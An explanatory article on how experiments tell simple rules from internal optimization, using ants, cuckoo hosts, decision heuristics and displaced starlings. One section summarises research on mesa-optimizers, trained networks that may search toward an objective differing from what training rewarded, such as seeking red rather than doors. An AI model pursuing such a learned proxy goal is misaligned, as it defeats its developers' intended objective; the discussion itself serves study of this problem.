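# Experiments that tell rules of thumb from internal optimization

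## What rules of thumb and internal optimization are, and why good behaviour does not tell them apart

A rule of thumb is a simple procedure that turns a few cues into an action without comparing the outcomes of the available actions. Internal optimization is a process inside an animal, a person or a machine that represents possible outcomes, evaluates them and picks the action that scores best. Both can produce behaviour that suits its surroundings, and in familiar surroundings that behaviour is often identical. Biologists, psychologists and computer scientists usually try to tell the two apart by changing the situation in a way that should affect one but not the other.

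A cue is something the subject can sense that normally goes with a payoff. The payoff is whatever the behaviour is supposed to secure, such as food, surviving offspring or a reward. For example, the smell of ripe fruit is a cue and the sugar is the payoff. A policy is what the subject would do in each situation it might meet. Behaviour is as-if optimal when it matches what an optimizer would do, whatever process produces it. The difference between the processes shows mostly when conditions change. For example, a small bird that feeds whatever gapes in its nest normally feeds its own chicks, but if a cuckoo lays there, the same rule leads it to feed the cuckoo's chick.

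### How an ant measures a room

Colonies of the ant *Leptothorax albipennis* (*Temnothorax albipennis* in newer work) live in flat cracks in rock. When something destroys the nest, scouts look for another with enough floor for the whole colony. For *Ants estimate area using Buffon's needle*, Mallon and Franks (2000) built artificial nests from cardboard and microscope slides. All 15 colonies that chose between a standard nest and one five-eighths the size took the standard one. So the ants can measure area, and their method has to work in the dark.

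A scout ant visits a candidate nest at least twice. On the first visit she wanders over the floor for a couple of minutes, laying a scent trail that only she responds to. On the next she takes a new path, which repeatedly crosses the old one. The geometry dates back to the Comte de Buffon in the eighteenth century. If two sets of lines with total lengths S and L are scattered at random over a surface and cross N times, the estimated area is 2SL/πN. With both lengths fixed, the estimate depends only on N, so the ant can treat frequent crossings as a sign of a small nest without doing any arithmetic. *The accuracy of Buffon's needle* (Mugford, 2001) reports that ants do keep the first path the same length whatever the size of the nest. The rule is also accurate. *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb* (Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, 2005) gives a measured 1.96-fold increase in crossing rate when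 the floor area was halved, close to the factor of 2 that the formula predicts.

Mallon and Franks also had to rule out other rules the ants might use. One was to measure the length of the walls, but 10 of 13 colonies chose a standard nest over a half-size nest with the same length of wall. Another was to use the average distance an ant walks before bumping into something. A barrier down the middle of a standard nest shortens that distance, yet 9 of 15 colonies moved into the nest with the barrier.

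The best test manipulated the scent trail. The experimenters covered the floor of a half-size nest with an acetate sheet that had holes over half its area, then pulled the sheet out fifteen minutes into the trial. This removed about half the trail, so a returning scout should have met her old path about as often as in a full-size nest. Eight of 20 colonies then moved into the half-size nest. In an earlier choice, which also included a double-size nest, only 1 colony in 16 had chosen half size. Removing the sheet changed the cue but not the floor area, and many colonies followed the cue. This is a cue-payoff conflict, in which the usual cue points to one action and the true payoff to another.

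### Two optimizers that are easy to confuse

Ants that judged nests well presumably left more descendants than ants that judged them badly, and over many generations this produced a good method without any scout working out Buffon's formula. Natural selection optimized the method by acting on ants, but whether anything inside an ant also optimizes is a separate question.

The same distinction applies in machine learning. Training adjusts a neural network step by step until it scores well on some measure. The finished network might be a bundle of rules, or it might run a search of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the training procedure the base optimizer, and calls a trained network that itself runs an optimization a mesa-optimizer. It defines a system as an optimizer only if the system searches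 internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, and can't be determined from its inputs and outputs alone. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

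Hubinger and colleagues also apply the distinction to evolution. Plants mostly carry out heuristics that evolution has already selected. Humans also plan, which is how they come to build computers, something quite new in evolutionary terms, and how some of them decide not to have children. The decision not to have children illustrates that an internal optimizer need not pursue what it was selected for. They present this only as an evocative analogy, and they admit it is unclear whether internal search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a system to pursue a coherent objective. Their definition is still a useful standard because it specifies what an experimenter would have to find.

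The word "optimise" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) point out in *Connecting behavioural biologists and psychologists*, a reply to their critics, that it can mean performing as well as possible or going through a process of looking for the best. A simple rule can do the first without the second, so good behaviour does not prove that there is an optimizer. Poor behaviour does not rule one out either, because a real search can get stuck on an option that beats its near neighbours and miss a much better one further off.

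### One policy, many mechanisms

Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe a case in which two different procedures must agree. Take The Best is a rule for choosing between two alternatives, such as deciding which of two cities is bigger. It checks one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable. As soon as a cue favours one city, the rule picks that city and ignores the remaining cues. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, gives every cue a weight and adds up the weighted cues.

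Suppose there are three cues, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. City A has a team in the top football league, which is the best cue. City B has a university and an exhibition centre, the two weaker cues. Take The Best stops at the football team and chooses A. Regression also chooses A, because it scores A at 1 and B at 3/4. The two procedures agree on every pair of cities, and so have the same policy, as long as Take The Best checks the cues in order of weight and each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones. Statisticians call such weights non-compensatory. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, regression scores B at 1.4 and chooses B, while Take The Best still chooses A.

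Regression adds up cues without representing the consequences of a choice, so it is not internal optimization in the sense above. But the same logic applies, because if two mechanisms share a policy, we cannot tell them apart from their choices, however many we record.

Even where policies differ in principle, they can be hard to tell apart in practice. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe a model of London magistrates deciding whether to grant unconditional bail. A small decision tree that looked at one cue at a time predicted about 88% of outcomes in cases the modellers had not used to build it. The magistrates, however, said they considered many factors, as the law requires. Another heuristic, which used all the cues, also predicted well, so one could not tell from the outcomes what information the magistrates had considered.

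Experimenters can get round this by measuring more than the choice itself. They can hide each cue behind a button on a screen and record which ones people open and when they stop. They can also measure how long people take to answer. Someone who compares numbers one digit at a time needs only the first digits to tell that 62 is larger than 47. But experiments from the 1960s found that the second digits affect how long people take even when the first digits differ. This counts against the one-digit-at-a-time rule, although people give the same answers the rule would.

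Behavioural ecologists often leave the mechanism unspecified and assume that evolved rules come close enough to the optimum for their models to work. This assumption is often reasonable for predicting behaviour in the environment where it evolved, but it is much less helpful in a new one.

### The green light

Every morning, a hypothetical forager can walk to a feeder under a green lamp, walk to a feeder under a red lamp, or stay in its burrow. Grain is under the green lamp on 95% of days and under the red lamp on the other 5%. A meal adds 10 units to the forager's payoff, and either walk subtracts 1.

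One possible forager follows the rule "go to green". Another is an internal optimizer, which multiplies the chance of grain by the value of grain and subtracts 1 for the walk. This gives 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 for green, 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 for red, and 0 for staying at home. The optimizer therefore also goes to green, and an observer could watch both foragers for a year and see no difference.

Suppose the experimenter swaps the lamps, so that the grain stays where it was but the lamp above it is red, and lets both foragers see the grain. The optimizer now values red at about 9 and green at about −1, so it goes to red. The forager that follows the rule still goes to green. If the experimenter swaps the lamps without letting the foragers see the grain, the optimizer has no reason to change its estimates, and both foragers go to green.

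Displacement means moving the subject, or the signals it uses to locate itself, so that a fixed course no longer leads to the goal. If the experimenter carries the forager to the far side of the field, with both lamps in view, both kinds of forager still go to green. The move would reveal a forager that had learned a different rule, "turn left at the burrow". To separate "go to green" from the optimizer, the experimenter has to put the forager somewhere it knows but from which it can see neither lamp. A forager following the rule then has no cue to act on, while an optimizer that knows the ground can work out a route.

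The last change is outcome revaluation, which means altering what an outcome is worth and then testing whether behaviour changes before the subject can relearn by trial and error. The experimenter feeds the forager the same grain in its burrow, far from either lamp, then makes it sick. Grain is now worth nothing, so the optimizer calculates a total of −1 for green and stays at home, while the rule-follower sets off for green as usual.

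| What the experimenter does | "Go to green" rule | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Green | Green |
| Swaps the lamps, grain in view | Green | Red |
| Swaps the lamps, grain hidden | Green | Green |
| Moves the forager, lamps in view | Green | Green |
| Moves the forager, lamps out of view | No instruction | Works out a route to green |
| Makes the grain worthless | Green | Stays at home |

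### Which observations carry evidence

Half the rows in that table are useless for telling the two foragers apart, and a likelihood ratio shows why. It compares how probable an observation is under one hypothesis with how probable it is under another:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(behaviour | optimizer) / P(behaviour | rule)

Suppose each kind of forager follows its mechanism on 90% of mornings and does something else on the other 10%. On an ordinary morning, both go to green with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9/0.9 = 1, and even a thousand such mornings leave the odds unchanged. After the grain becomes worthless, the optimizer stays at home with probability 0.9 and the rule-follower with probability at most 0.1. Seeing a forager stay at home on one morning then multiplies the odds that it is an optimizer by at least 9.

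The 5% of mornings that are natural exceptions might help distinguish an optimizer from a rule-follower without an experiment. If the forager can smell from its burrow where the grain is, an optimizer should go to red on those mornings and a rule-follower should not. Otherwise, those mornings are as uninformative as the rest.

The same calculation can be done with real data from the ants. Suppose ants that count crossings would split evenly between the full-size nest and the half-size nest with the missing trail, while ants that sense true area would choose the small one 1 time in 16, as in the earlier experiment. Then 8 choices of the small nest out of 20 are about 9,000 times more probable if the ants count crossings. This ratio depends heavily on the 1 in 16, which came from a choice among three nests. If area-sensing ants would choose the small nest as often as 1 time in 5, the ratio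 drops to about 5, which still favours counting crossings.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model from the agent's policy. The proof applies to agents that are competent at many goals, but the forager has only been observed pursuing one. Giving an agent a new goal and checking whether it still does well is close to outcome revaluation on a large scale, so the theorem supports varying the situation. It doesn't show that the agent optimizes internally, since a policy can contain the information needed to simulate the world without the agent running any simulation when it chooses.

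### What can spoil a test

The most common problem is that the subject lacks information an optimizer would need. Suppose there is an even chance that the sick forager never connected its sickness with the grain. An optimizer would then go to green with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Walking to green now favours the rule by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1, instead of 9 to 1, while staying at home still favours the optimizer by 5 to 1. So a failure to adjust is weaker evidence than an adjustment, at least when nobody has checked what the subject knows.

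The ant experiment has the same problem. The ants' mistake when the trail is missing shows that they use crossings to choose a nest, but not how they use them. An ant that carefully compared the consequences of living in each nest would make the same mistake if crossings were its only way to judge size.

An agent that lacks skill, like one that lacks information, may keep failing at a goal it is pursuing. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI agents in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a language model move around a grid towards a goal square. In some grids a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key, which it did every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. This looks like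 a rule such as "fetch keys" persisting after it stopped being useful, but it could also be ordinary confusion about the layout, and the moves alone aren't enough to tell which. Partly for this reason, the researchers also looked inside the model, where they could decode a rough map of its own position and the goal.

Subjects can also learn during the test. A rule-follower that finds bad grain under the green lamp every morning may well stop going after a week, and if the experimenter averages over the week, this trial and error looks like foresight. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, explain that a subject that has only stored how much reward each action brought in the past must experience the changed situation before those stored values can change, whereas one that computes values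 from a model of what leads to what can act correctly at once. The cleanest tests therefore use the first choice after the change, or withhold the outcome so that the subject has nothing to learn from.

The subject may also be pursuing a different currency from the one the researchers assumed. A currency is the quantity that a model of optimal behaviour assumes an animal maximizes, such as energy gained per hour. For example, a forager may judge the food correctly but avoid the richer feeder because hawks hunt there. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) discuss two explanations for animals that seem to choose badly. The animals' rules may work well where they evolved and badly in the laboratory, or the researchers may be wrong about what the best choice is, often because they have oversimplified the problem.

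An internal optimizer could also have the cue itself as its goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. Training rewards the agent for reaching doors, but it could equally have learned to seek red things, and only a maze with blue doors would reveal the difference. Similarly, a forager that planned each morning how to reach green light would look like a rule-follower in the lamp-swapping test. But it would still find its way to the green light if it started out of sight of the lamps, as any other planner would.

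### Between a rule and an optimizer

A subject may also use both processes, or one of many in between. A forager could store a value for each action, learned from past meals, and choose the action with the highest value. Psychologists call this model-free learning, and it compares options without representing what will happen. Or the forager could store predictions of where each action tends to lead, and combine them with the current value of those places. Russek and colleagues show in simulations that this second kind of learner adjusts at once when a reward changes, so it would pass the worthless-grain test. But in its basic form it cannot adjust when a barrier closes the usual path, because its stored predictions still follow that path, so it would fail a detour test.

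Plans can be stored as well. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) consider the idea that habits are sequences of actions joined together, and that a goal-directed process chooses between whole sequences and single actions. A forager that works this way might make a sensible decision to set off, then complete the trip without evaluating each step.

Partial look-ahead mixes the two in a single calculation. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) describe a planner that simulates the next k steps, adds up the expected rewards, and uses a stored habitual value for everything after that. The planner is purely habitual when k = 0 and becomes a full planner as k grows. They tested 30 people on a three-stage task, giving half of them two seconds for each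 response and the other half 0.7 seconds. In both groups, the model that best fit people's first choice combined full planning with a version that looked one step ahead and then relied on habit. The group with less time relied more on the shallower version.

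## Small birds that raise cuckoos

The common cuckoo, *Cuculus canorus*, never builds a nest. The female finds the nest of a small bird that is still laying, then takes less than ten seconds to remove one egg, lay her own in its place and leave. Biologists call her a brood parasite and the small bird her host. Her egg usually hatches first, and within hours the chick, still naked and blind, pushes everything else out of the nest. The host parents feed it for about 20 days in the nest and two weeks afterwards, while it grows to six times their weight. Davies (1999) puts the hosts' reproductive success from such a nest at zero in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*.

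Cuckoos create a natural cue-payoff conflict, because the begging continues after the hosts' own offspring are gone. Some hosts defend themselves, mostly by throwing out strange eggs and occasionally by abandoning a strange chick. Experimenters can find out which cues the hosts use by changing the eggs, the sounds and the length of care.

### Odd eggs and remembered eggs

A host that throws out a cuckoo egg could be rejecting whichever egg looks different from most of the others, a rule called discordancy. Or it could be comparing each egg with a template, a learned or inborn memory of what its own eggs look like. A cuckoo normally leaves one egg among several, so both rules usually pick out the same egg. To tell the rules apart, an experimenter has to put the host's own eggs in the minority. A bird that uses discordancy should then throw out its own egg.

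*Mechanisms of Avian Egg Recognition* (Rothstein 1974) reports this test on gray catbirds in North America. Catbird eggs are plain blue-green, while those of the local brood parasite, the cowbird, are whitish with brown and gray spots. At 17 nests, the catbirds had either only cowbird eggs or one egg of their own among two or more foreign ones. They threw out the foreign eggs every time. Most of the foreign eggs were painted plaster, so Rothstein also checked that the birds weren't just rejecting plaster. At four nests he replaced the whole clutch with three plaster cowbird eggs and one plaster catbird egg, and the catbirds kept the plaster catbird egg.

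To find out where the template comes from, Rothstein also replaced the first egg in 11 catbird nests with a plaster cowbird egg. In 3 nests the cowbird egg was gone by that afternoon, when there was no other egg to compare it with. But 4 of the 11 nests still had it after two days, compared with 2 of 29 nests that received it after the catbirds had laid at least two eggs. This suggests that some birds were still learning what their own eggs looked like.

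At one nest, Rothstein replaced each new catbird egg with a plaster cowbird egg until the birds were sitting on four plaster eggs. He then added a real catbird egg. Within four days it had disappeared, while the plaster eggs remained. His explanation is that the catbirds had learned to recognize the plaster eggs as their own and then threw out the real one. This was only one nest, and nobody saw the birds remove the egg, but the result is what we would expect if catbirds learn what their own eggs look like.

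Experiments on great reed warblers, which are common cuckoo hosts in Europe, gave less clear results. Researchers in Hungary painted large brown spots on the warblers' own eggs and varied how many eggs they painted.

| Eggs in the nest | What discordancy predicts | Nests where birds rejected a painted egg |
|---|---|---|
| One painted, the rest normal | Reject the painted egg | 6 of 19 |
| All painted | Reject nothing | 3 of 9 |
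| All painted except one | Reject the normal egg | 8 of 30 |

The second row favours a template, because a third of the birds rejected eggs when no egg stood out. In the third row, birds at 4 of the 30 nests also threw out their own unpainted egg, as discordancy predicts. The researchers concluded that the population uses both methods, but the evidence for discordancy is weak. Birds at 25 control nests rejected nothing, but if four such losses were spread at random across all 55 nests, all four would be in the experimental group about 8% of the time.

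Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, put single eggs into finished nests before the owners had laid anything, so the birds had no other eggs to compare them with. The warblers rejected all 12 plain budgerigar eggs and 10 of 12 budgerigar eggs with painted spots, but accepted all 10 eggs from other warblers of their own species. Discordancy can't explain this without a second egg in the nest. The rule "throw out anything that appears before you start laying" can't explain it either, because the birds would then have rejected the warbler eggs too. The ordinary reed warbler, a close relative, does seem to follow that rule, since according to Davies it rejects even well-matched eggs that arrive before its own first egg.

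### One chick that sounds like a brood

A young cuckoo needs about as much food as a whole brood of reed warblers, but it has only one mouth to show. In experiments from 1998, Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble investigated how it gets reed warblers to bring that much. They first tested whether its size was enough by giving reed warblers a single blackbird or song thrush chick of the same mass as a cuckoo. The warblers fed this chick more slowly than they fed a cuckoo.

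The team then added sound. A single reed warbler chick makes about 0.3 begging calls per second, a blackbird or thrush chick about one, a whole reed warbler brood about 3.6, and a single cuckoo chick 5.6. When a loudspeaker next to the blackbird or thrush chick played cuckoo calls, the warblers brought the chick as much food as they would bring a cuckoo. Recordings of a reed warbler brood had the same effect, so the warblers seem to respond to the sound of many chicks. To check that the loudspeaker itself wasn't the cause, the team played the calls of a single reed warbler chick at nests with normal broods, and feeding did not increase.

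*Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) explains that reed warblers respond to both the total area of open mouths and the rate of calling. A cuckoo chick has too little mouth area and makes up for it by calling faster. But *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports that exaggerated begging calls reduced care in a less common host.

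The loudspeaker increases the calling without adding any hungry chicks, and the parents work harder even though they can see only one mouth. This is evidence against the idea that they count their chicks and work out how much each one needs. But a parent could also treat mouth area and calling as two imperfect signs of hunger, then weigh the benefit of another trip. The loudspeaker would fool this parent too, because faster calling usually means more hunger. The experiment with the ants' scent trail left the same question open.

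### When the parents stop feeding

In one Czech population, reed warblers deserted 9 of 57 cuckoo chicks before the chicks could leave the nest. This is puzzling, because these birds accept any chick that an experimenter puts in their nest. Grim (2006), in *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host*, tested three possible explanations:

- **Time limit:** parents stop after a certain number of days of care.
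- **Parental fatigue:** parents stop when the chicks have demanded too much work.
- **Single chick:** parents stop because there is only one chick in the nest.

A cuckoo chick is alone, eats a lot and stays a long time, and any of these could explain why parents sometimes desert it. Grim separated these explanations by cross-fostering, which means moving chicks between nests. He made broods of one or four reed warbler chicks, then swapped broods whose ages differed by four to five days on average. Parents given younger chicks had to keep feeding for longer than usual, while those given older chicks could stop sooner. In the control nests, he either left the chicks where they were or swapped them for chicks of the same age.

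If parents desert because of fatigue, they should do so mainly when they have four chicks and prolonged care. A lone chick with prolonged care needs less than half as much food as a normal brood, even with the extra days, so it shouldn't exhaust the parents. If parents desert because they have only one chick, they should desert lone chicks whatever the length of care. If they have a time limit, they should desert after prolonged care whether they have one chick or four. Grim took five breeding seasons to collect 105 nests.

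| Brood | Prolonged care | Normal or shortened care |
|---|---|---|
| Four chicks | 3 of 13 deserted | 0 of 41 deserted |
| One chick | 3 of 14 deserted | 0 of 37 deserted |

Only the time limit fits all the results in the table. All six desertions were among the 27 prolonged nests, which would happen by chance about once in 5,400 times if desertions were spread at random across the 105 nests. The evidence against fatigue is less decisive, because three desertions in each group are too few to rule out some effect of workload. However, a cuckoo chick outgrows a normal brood at eight or nine days old, and the Czech warblers that deserted one did so when it was 14.6 days old on average, later than we would expect if fatigue were the cause.

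Grim also considered whether the parents were reacting to the sudden swap to younger chicks. They typically deserted three to six days after the swap, which is too late for a reaction to the change itself. Parents whose chicks were swapped for older ones saw an equally large change and never deserted. Kinship can't explain the result either, because the parents in the shortened group were also feeding other birds' chicks.

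Reed warblers normally care for chicks in the nest for 11 or 12 days, and a cuckoo probably can't leave before day 16 or 17. A parent that stops at around day 13 therefore gets rid of cuckoos without recognizing them, which Grim calls "discrimination without recognition". In this experiment, the same time limit led some parents to abandon healthy chicks of their own species. But 21 of the 27 pairs with prolonged care kept feeding until at least one chick left the nest, so not every parent has such a strict limit.

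### Why so many hosts accept cuckoo eggs

The dunnock, a favourite host in Britain, lays plain turquoise eggs and accepts a pale brown, densely spotted cuckoo egg among them. Biologists explain this kind of acceptance in two ways. Under evolutionary lag, hosts would do better to reject the egg but haven't yet evolved to do so. Under equilibrium, accepting is already the best policy once the harm from mistakes is included.

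Cowbirds provide some of the best evidence for lag. They spread through North America over the last two hundred years as people cleared forests, reaching many new hosts. Davies reports that their old hosts, in grassland and scrub, reject cowbird eggs more than the new forest hosts do. Old host species that lose more to cowbirds also reject more, but there is no such pattern among the new hosts, as one would expect if they hadn't had time to adapt.

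The argument for equilibrium starts from the mistakes hosts make when they reject eggs. Davies calculates what reed warblers gain by rejecting a cuckoo egg that looks very like their own. A pair that accepts every egg keeps all four of its own if there is no cuckoo and none if there is one. A pair that tries to reject the cuckoo egg picks the right one 70% of the time, but cracks an average of half an egg of its own in the process. In a parasitized nest, it keeps an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs. In a nest without a cuckoo, it mistakenly rejects an average of 1.2 of its own eggs 30% of the time, so it keeps an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 3.64.

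Rejecting therefore gains 1.75 eggs if there is a cuckoo and loses 0.36 if there isn't, so it is the better choice only when cuckoos parasitize more than about 17% of nests. (Davies rounds 3.64 down to 3.6 and gets 19%.) The parasitism rate was 6% across Britain, and at his study sites it was 22% one year and 9% the next. Accepting a well-matched egg may therefore often be the better choice, but this doesn't explain why dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs, which look nothing like their own.

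Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995), in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution*, argue for equilibrium in more detail, using great reed warblers in Japan. The birds rejected 61.5% of cuckoo eggs, but 31 of 33 birds rejected an egg painted dark brown. Nearly all of them could reject an egg that looked different enough, so a lack of that ability does not explain why they accepted the other cuckoo eggs.

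Acceptance was more common among birds that bred in the middle of the season, which were younger on average. Lotem and colleagues suggest that these birds were still learning what their own eggs looked like. In one experiment, soon after a bird laid each egg, the researchers replaced it with a dark brown one. Only 10 of 17 mid-season birds rejected the brown eggs, compared with 18 of 19 early-season birds. But when mid-season birds had a normal clutch with one brown egg in it, 12 of 13 rejected the brown egg, so seeing their own eggs evidently helped.

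Young females also lay more variable clutches, so a beginner that threw out anything unusual would risk losing her own eggs. Lotem and colleagues compare the risks in a model that simplifies to:

p × (1 − e) × (X − 1) > (1 − p) × e

Here p is the chance that the nest contains a cuckoo egg, e is the chance of picking the wrong egg, and X is the normal number of eggs. The left side is the expected gain from removing a cuckoo egg, which saves X − 1 eggs because the cuckoo has already taken one. The right side is the expected loss from throwing out one's own egg when there is no cuckoo. The host does better by rejecting when the left side is larger.

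Suppose a bird normally has four eggs and makes mistakes 20% of the time. If cuckoos parasitize 20% of nests, the gain from rejecting is 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.48 and the loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the bird should reject. If they parasitize only 5%, the gain falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 0.19, so it should accept.

The weak point of the equilibrium explanation is that nobody knows how many mistakes young birds would make if they tried to reject cuckoo eggs. At the 20% parasitism rate that the Japanese site had in two of the three years, a bird with four eggs would have to be wrong 43% of the time for acceptance to be the better strategy. Lotem and colleagues estimated that birds mistakenly ejected eggs at fewer than 14% of nests without a cuckoo egg, although that figure came mostly from birds that were already good at rejecting. The explanation therefore depends on parasitism being much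 rarer across the wider region, perhaps 1% to 6%. Lotem and colleagues think this is likely, but don't claim the birds' behaviour is exactly optimal.

In 1993, Lotem had also proposed an explanation for why hosts that reject cuckoo eggs still accept cuckoo chicks. A bird that learns what its eggs look like from its first clutch will usually see some of its own, even if there is a cuckoo egg among them. But a young cuckoo is alone in the nest. A parent that learned what chicks look like from a first brood consisting of one cuckoo would reject its own chicks for the rest of its life, so the rule "accept any chick in the nest" does better than learning.

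Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, argues that this can't be the general explanation. The model assumes that hosts have to learn to recognize parasites, but in many species first-time breeders often reject them. Some hosts also reject chicks, such as gerygones, small Australian birds that throw living bronze-cuckoo chicks out of the nest. Grim favours the explanation that hosts that are good at rejecting eggs rarely meet a cuckoo chick, so there is little selection for rejecting chicks. Gerygones fit this explanation because they accept cuckoo eggs.

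### A threshold that moves

How different does an egg have to look before a bird should throw it out? The optimal acceptance threshold hypothesis holds that the answer depends on the risk of parasitism and on the cost of each kind of mistake. For the oddest egg in the nest, the bird should reject when

P(look | cuckoo egg) / P(look | own egg) > (1 − p) × C / (p × B)

The left side is a likelihood ratio, how often a cuckoo egg looks like this divided by how often the bird's own oddest egg does. B is what the bird gains by removing a cuckoo egg, and C is what it loses by removing one of its own.

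For reed warblers, Davies's figures suggest that B is about 2.5 eggs and C about 1.2. With a 6% risk of parasitism, the right side is 0.94 × 1.2 / (0.06 × 2.5), or about 7.5. With a 22% risk, it is about 1.7. So if a cuckoo egg is four times as likely as one of the warbler's own to have a given appearance, the warbler should keep an egg that looks like that when the risk is 6% and throw it out when the risk is 22%.

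Reed warblers reject more eggs when the risk of parasitism seems higher. They rejected only 3% of well-matched model eggs, but 56% after Davies and a colleague put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. At Wicken Fen in England, parasitism fell from 22% of nests in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in the mid-1990s. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected poorly matched eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies considers this too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably adjusting their behavior.

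An encounter with a foreign egg can have a similar effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, studied grey bushchats in Yunnan, China, which lay blue eggs. When the researchers added a blue model egg, birds at only 1 of 18 nests rejected it. At 11 other nests, they first added a white egg from another species, waited until the bushchats had thrown it out, and then added the blue one. Birds at 6 of these 11 nests rejected the blue egg. They were probably not unusually strict birds, since bushchats rejected the white egg at 14 of 15 nests in a separate test.

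This change alone doesn't show that the bushchats calculate risks, because a simple rule could produce it too: "Keep eggs that look roughly like yours, but if you have just thrown one out, keep only eggs that look very like yours." This rule uses a memory of what happened and never compares the outcomes of keeping and rejecting an egg. An internal optimizer would also become stricter in this experiment, but it would do so by raising its estimate of p and working out the best action again.

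A test would have to change the consequences of accepting an egg while keeping the cues the same. Li and colleagues' experiment came close to this by accident. The bushchats received the blue egg only after rejecting a white one, so it arrived later in incubation, when a real cuckoo egg might not have had time to hatch. Accepting it would therefore have done less harm, yet the birds rejected it more often. This fits the rule better than the optimizer, but only if the birds could have known that the egg was too late. They had also had longer to learn their own eggs, which might have made the blue one easier to spot. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control for the stage of incubation.

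### Foresight and selection

Lotem and colleagues found that when great reed warblers rejected a whole clutch of brown eggs, in 26 of 28 cases they threw the eggs out one by one and deserted only when the nest was empty or had a single original egg left. A bird that foresaw the empty nest could have left straight away and started again somewhere else. Instead, the warblers threw out the eggs as they normally would a cuckoo egg, then deserted as they normally do when a nest is empty.

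This looks much more like a pair of rules than a plan, though the test isn't severe. No cuckoo replaces an entire clutch, so the birds had no experience of the situation, and throwing out four eggs may not have taken them much time. A bird might still look ahead when choosing where to nest or when to make another feeding trip.

Identifying the rule a bird uses does not reveal how selection shaped it. A warbler that keeps a cuckoo egg because it looks similar enough may use the same rule whether its threshold is out of date or already the best compromise. Similarly, the time limit on feeding chicks may have spread because it protects warblers from cuckoos, or it may be older than the cuckoo problem and come from hormones that keep parents feeding for a fixed period. In pied flycatchers, the hormone prolactin stays high for 16 or 17 days after incubation begins and then drops, even if an experimenter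 has delayed hatching. Grim suggests studying the time limit in populations with and without cuckoos. If cuckoos are the reason for it, selection should have favoured it more strongly where they are present.

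## Migrating birds and pigeons moved off course

The experiments on cuckoo hosts changed what a bird saw or heard at its nest, while experiments on navigation can move the bird itself or alter the signals it uses to work out where it is. Migrating songbirds suit these experiments because in many species the young set out in autumn without their parents for wintering grounds they have never seen.

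One way for a migrating bird to reach its goal is vector navigation, which means flying in a set compass direction for a set time or distance. Chernetsov and Utvenko (2025), in *Do first-time avian migrants know where they are going*, describe the basic programme as flying in one direction for some days, changing to a second direction for some more days, and continuing until the programme runs out. The other way is true navigation, which means finding the direction of a goal even from an unfamiliar place. The bird needs a compass and some kind of map for this, where a map is any information about its position relative to the goal.

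In *Displacement experiments in night migrating passerines*, Rabøl (2023) gives the example of robins that breed around the Åland Islands in the Baltic and winter near Barcelona. Their course is 214.5° clockwise from north. The distance is 2,427 km, or nine flights of nine hours at 30 km per hour. On a flat map, the journey takes a robin 2,000 km south and 1,375 km west.

Suppose someone carries a robin 1,000 km east before it leaves. The two kinds of navigation then give different results:

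vector navigator's end point = start + displacement + programmed flight

true navigator's course = goal − (start + displacement)

The vector navigator ends up 1,000 km east of its usual winter quarters. The true navigator now has to cover 2,375 km to the west and 2,000 km to the south, on a course of about 230°. That is only 15° from the old course, and individual birds easily vary by that much. The test distinguishes the two much better if the bird is moved when it has almost arrived. A bird with 300 km left to fly to the southwest, carried 600 km south-southeast, would have to turn northwest to reach its goal.

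### Perdeck's starlings

The Dutch biologist Albert Perdeck ran this sharper test on starlings he caught near The Hague during their autumn migration. Most of them were heading for northern France, the British Isles or places nearby. His team flew 7,460 juveniles and 3,787 adults to Switzerland between 1948 and 1957, and another 2,703 juveniles and 885 adults to Barcelona between 1959 and 1962. The birds wore numbered rings so that Perdeck could learn where people later found them.

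For *Revisiting Perdeck's massive avian migration experiments debunks alternative social interpretations*, Pot, Visser and colleagues (2024) digitized the paper records. People had found 258 juveniles and 101 adults from the Swiss releases, and 130 juveniles and 31 adults from the Spanish ones. The researchers calculated directions only from birds found in the same autumn or winter, more than 50 km from where they started.

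| Starlings | Mean direction | Number of birds |
|---|---|---|
| Juveniles released in the Netherlands | 220° | 100 |
| Juveniles released in Switzerland | 237° | 64 |
| Adults released in Switzerland, found in autumn | 211° | 12 |
| Adults released in Switzerland, found in winter | 293° | 12 |
| Juveniles released in Spain | 246° | 18 |
| Adults released in Spain, found in winter | 287° | 5 |

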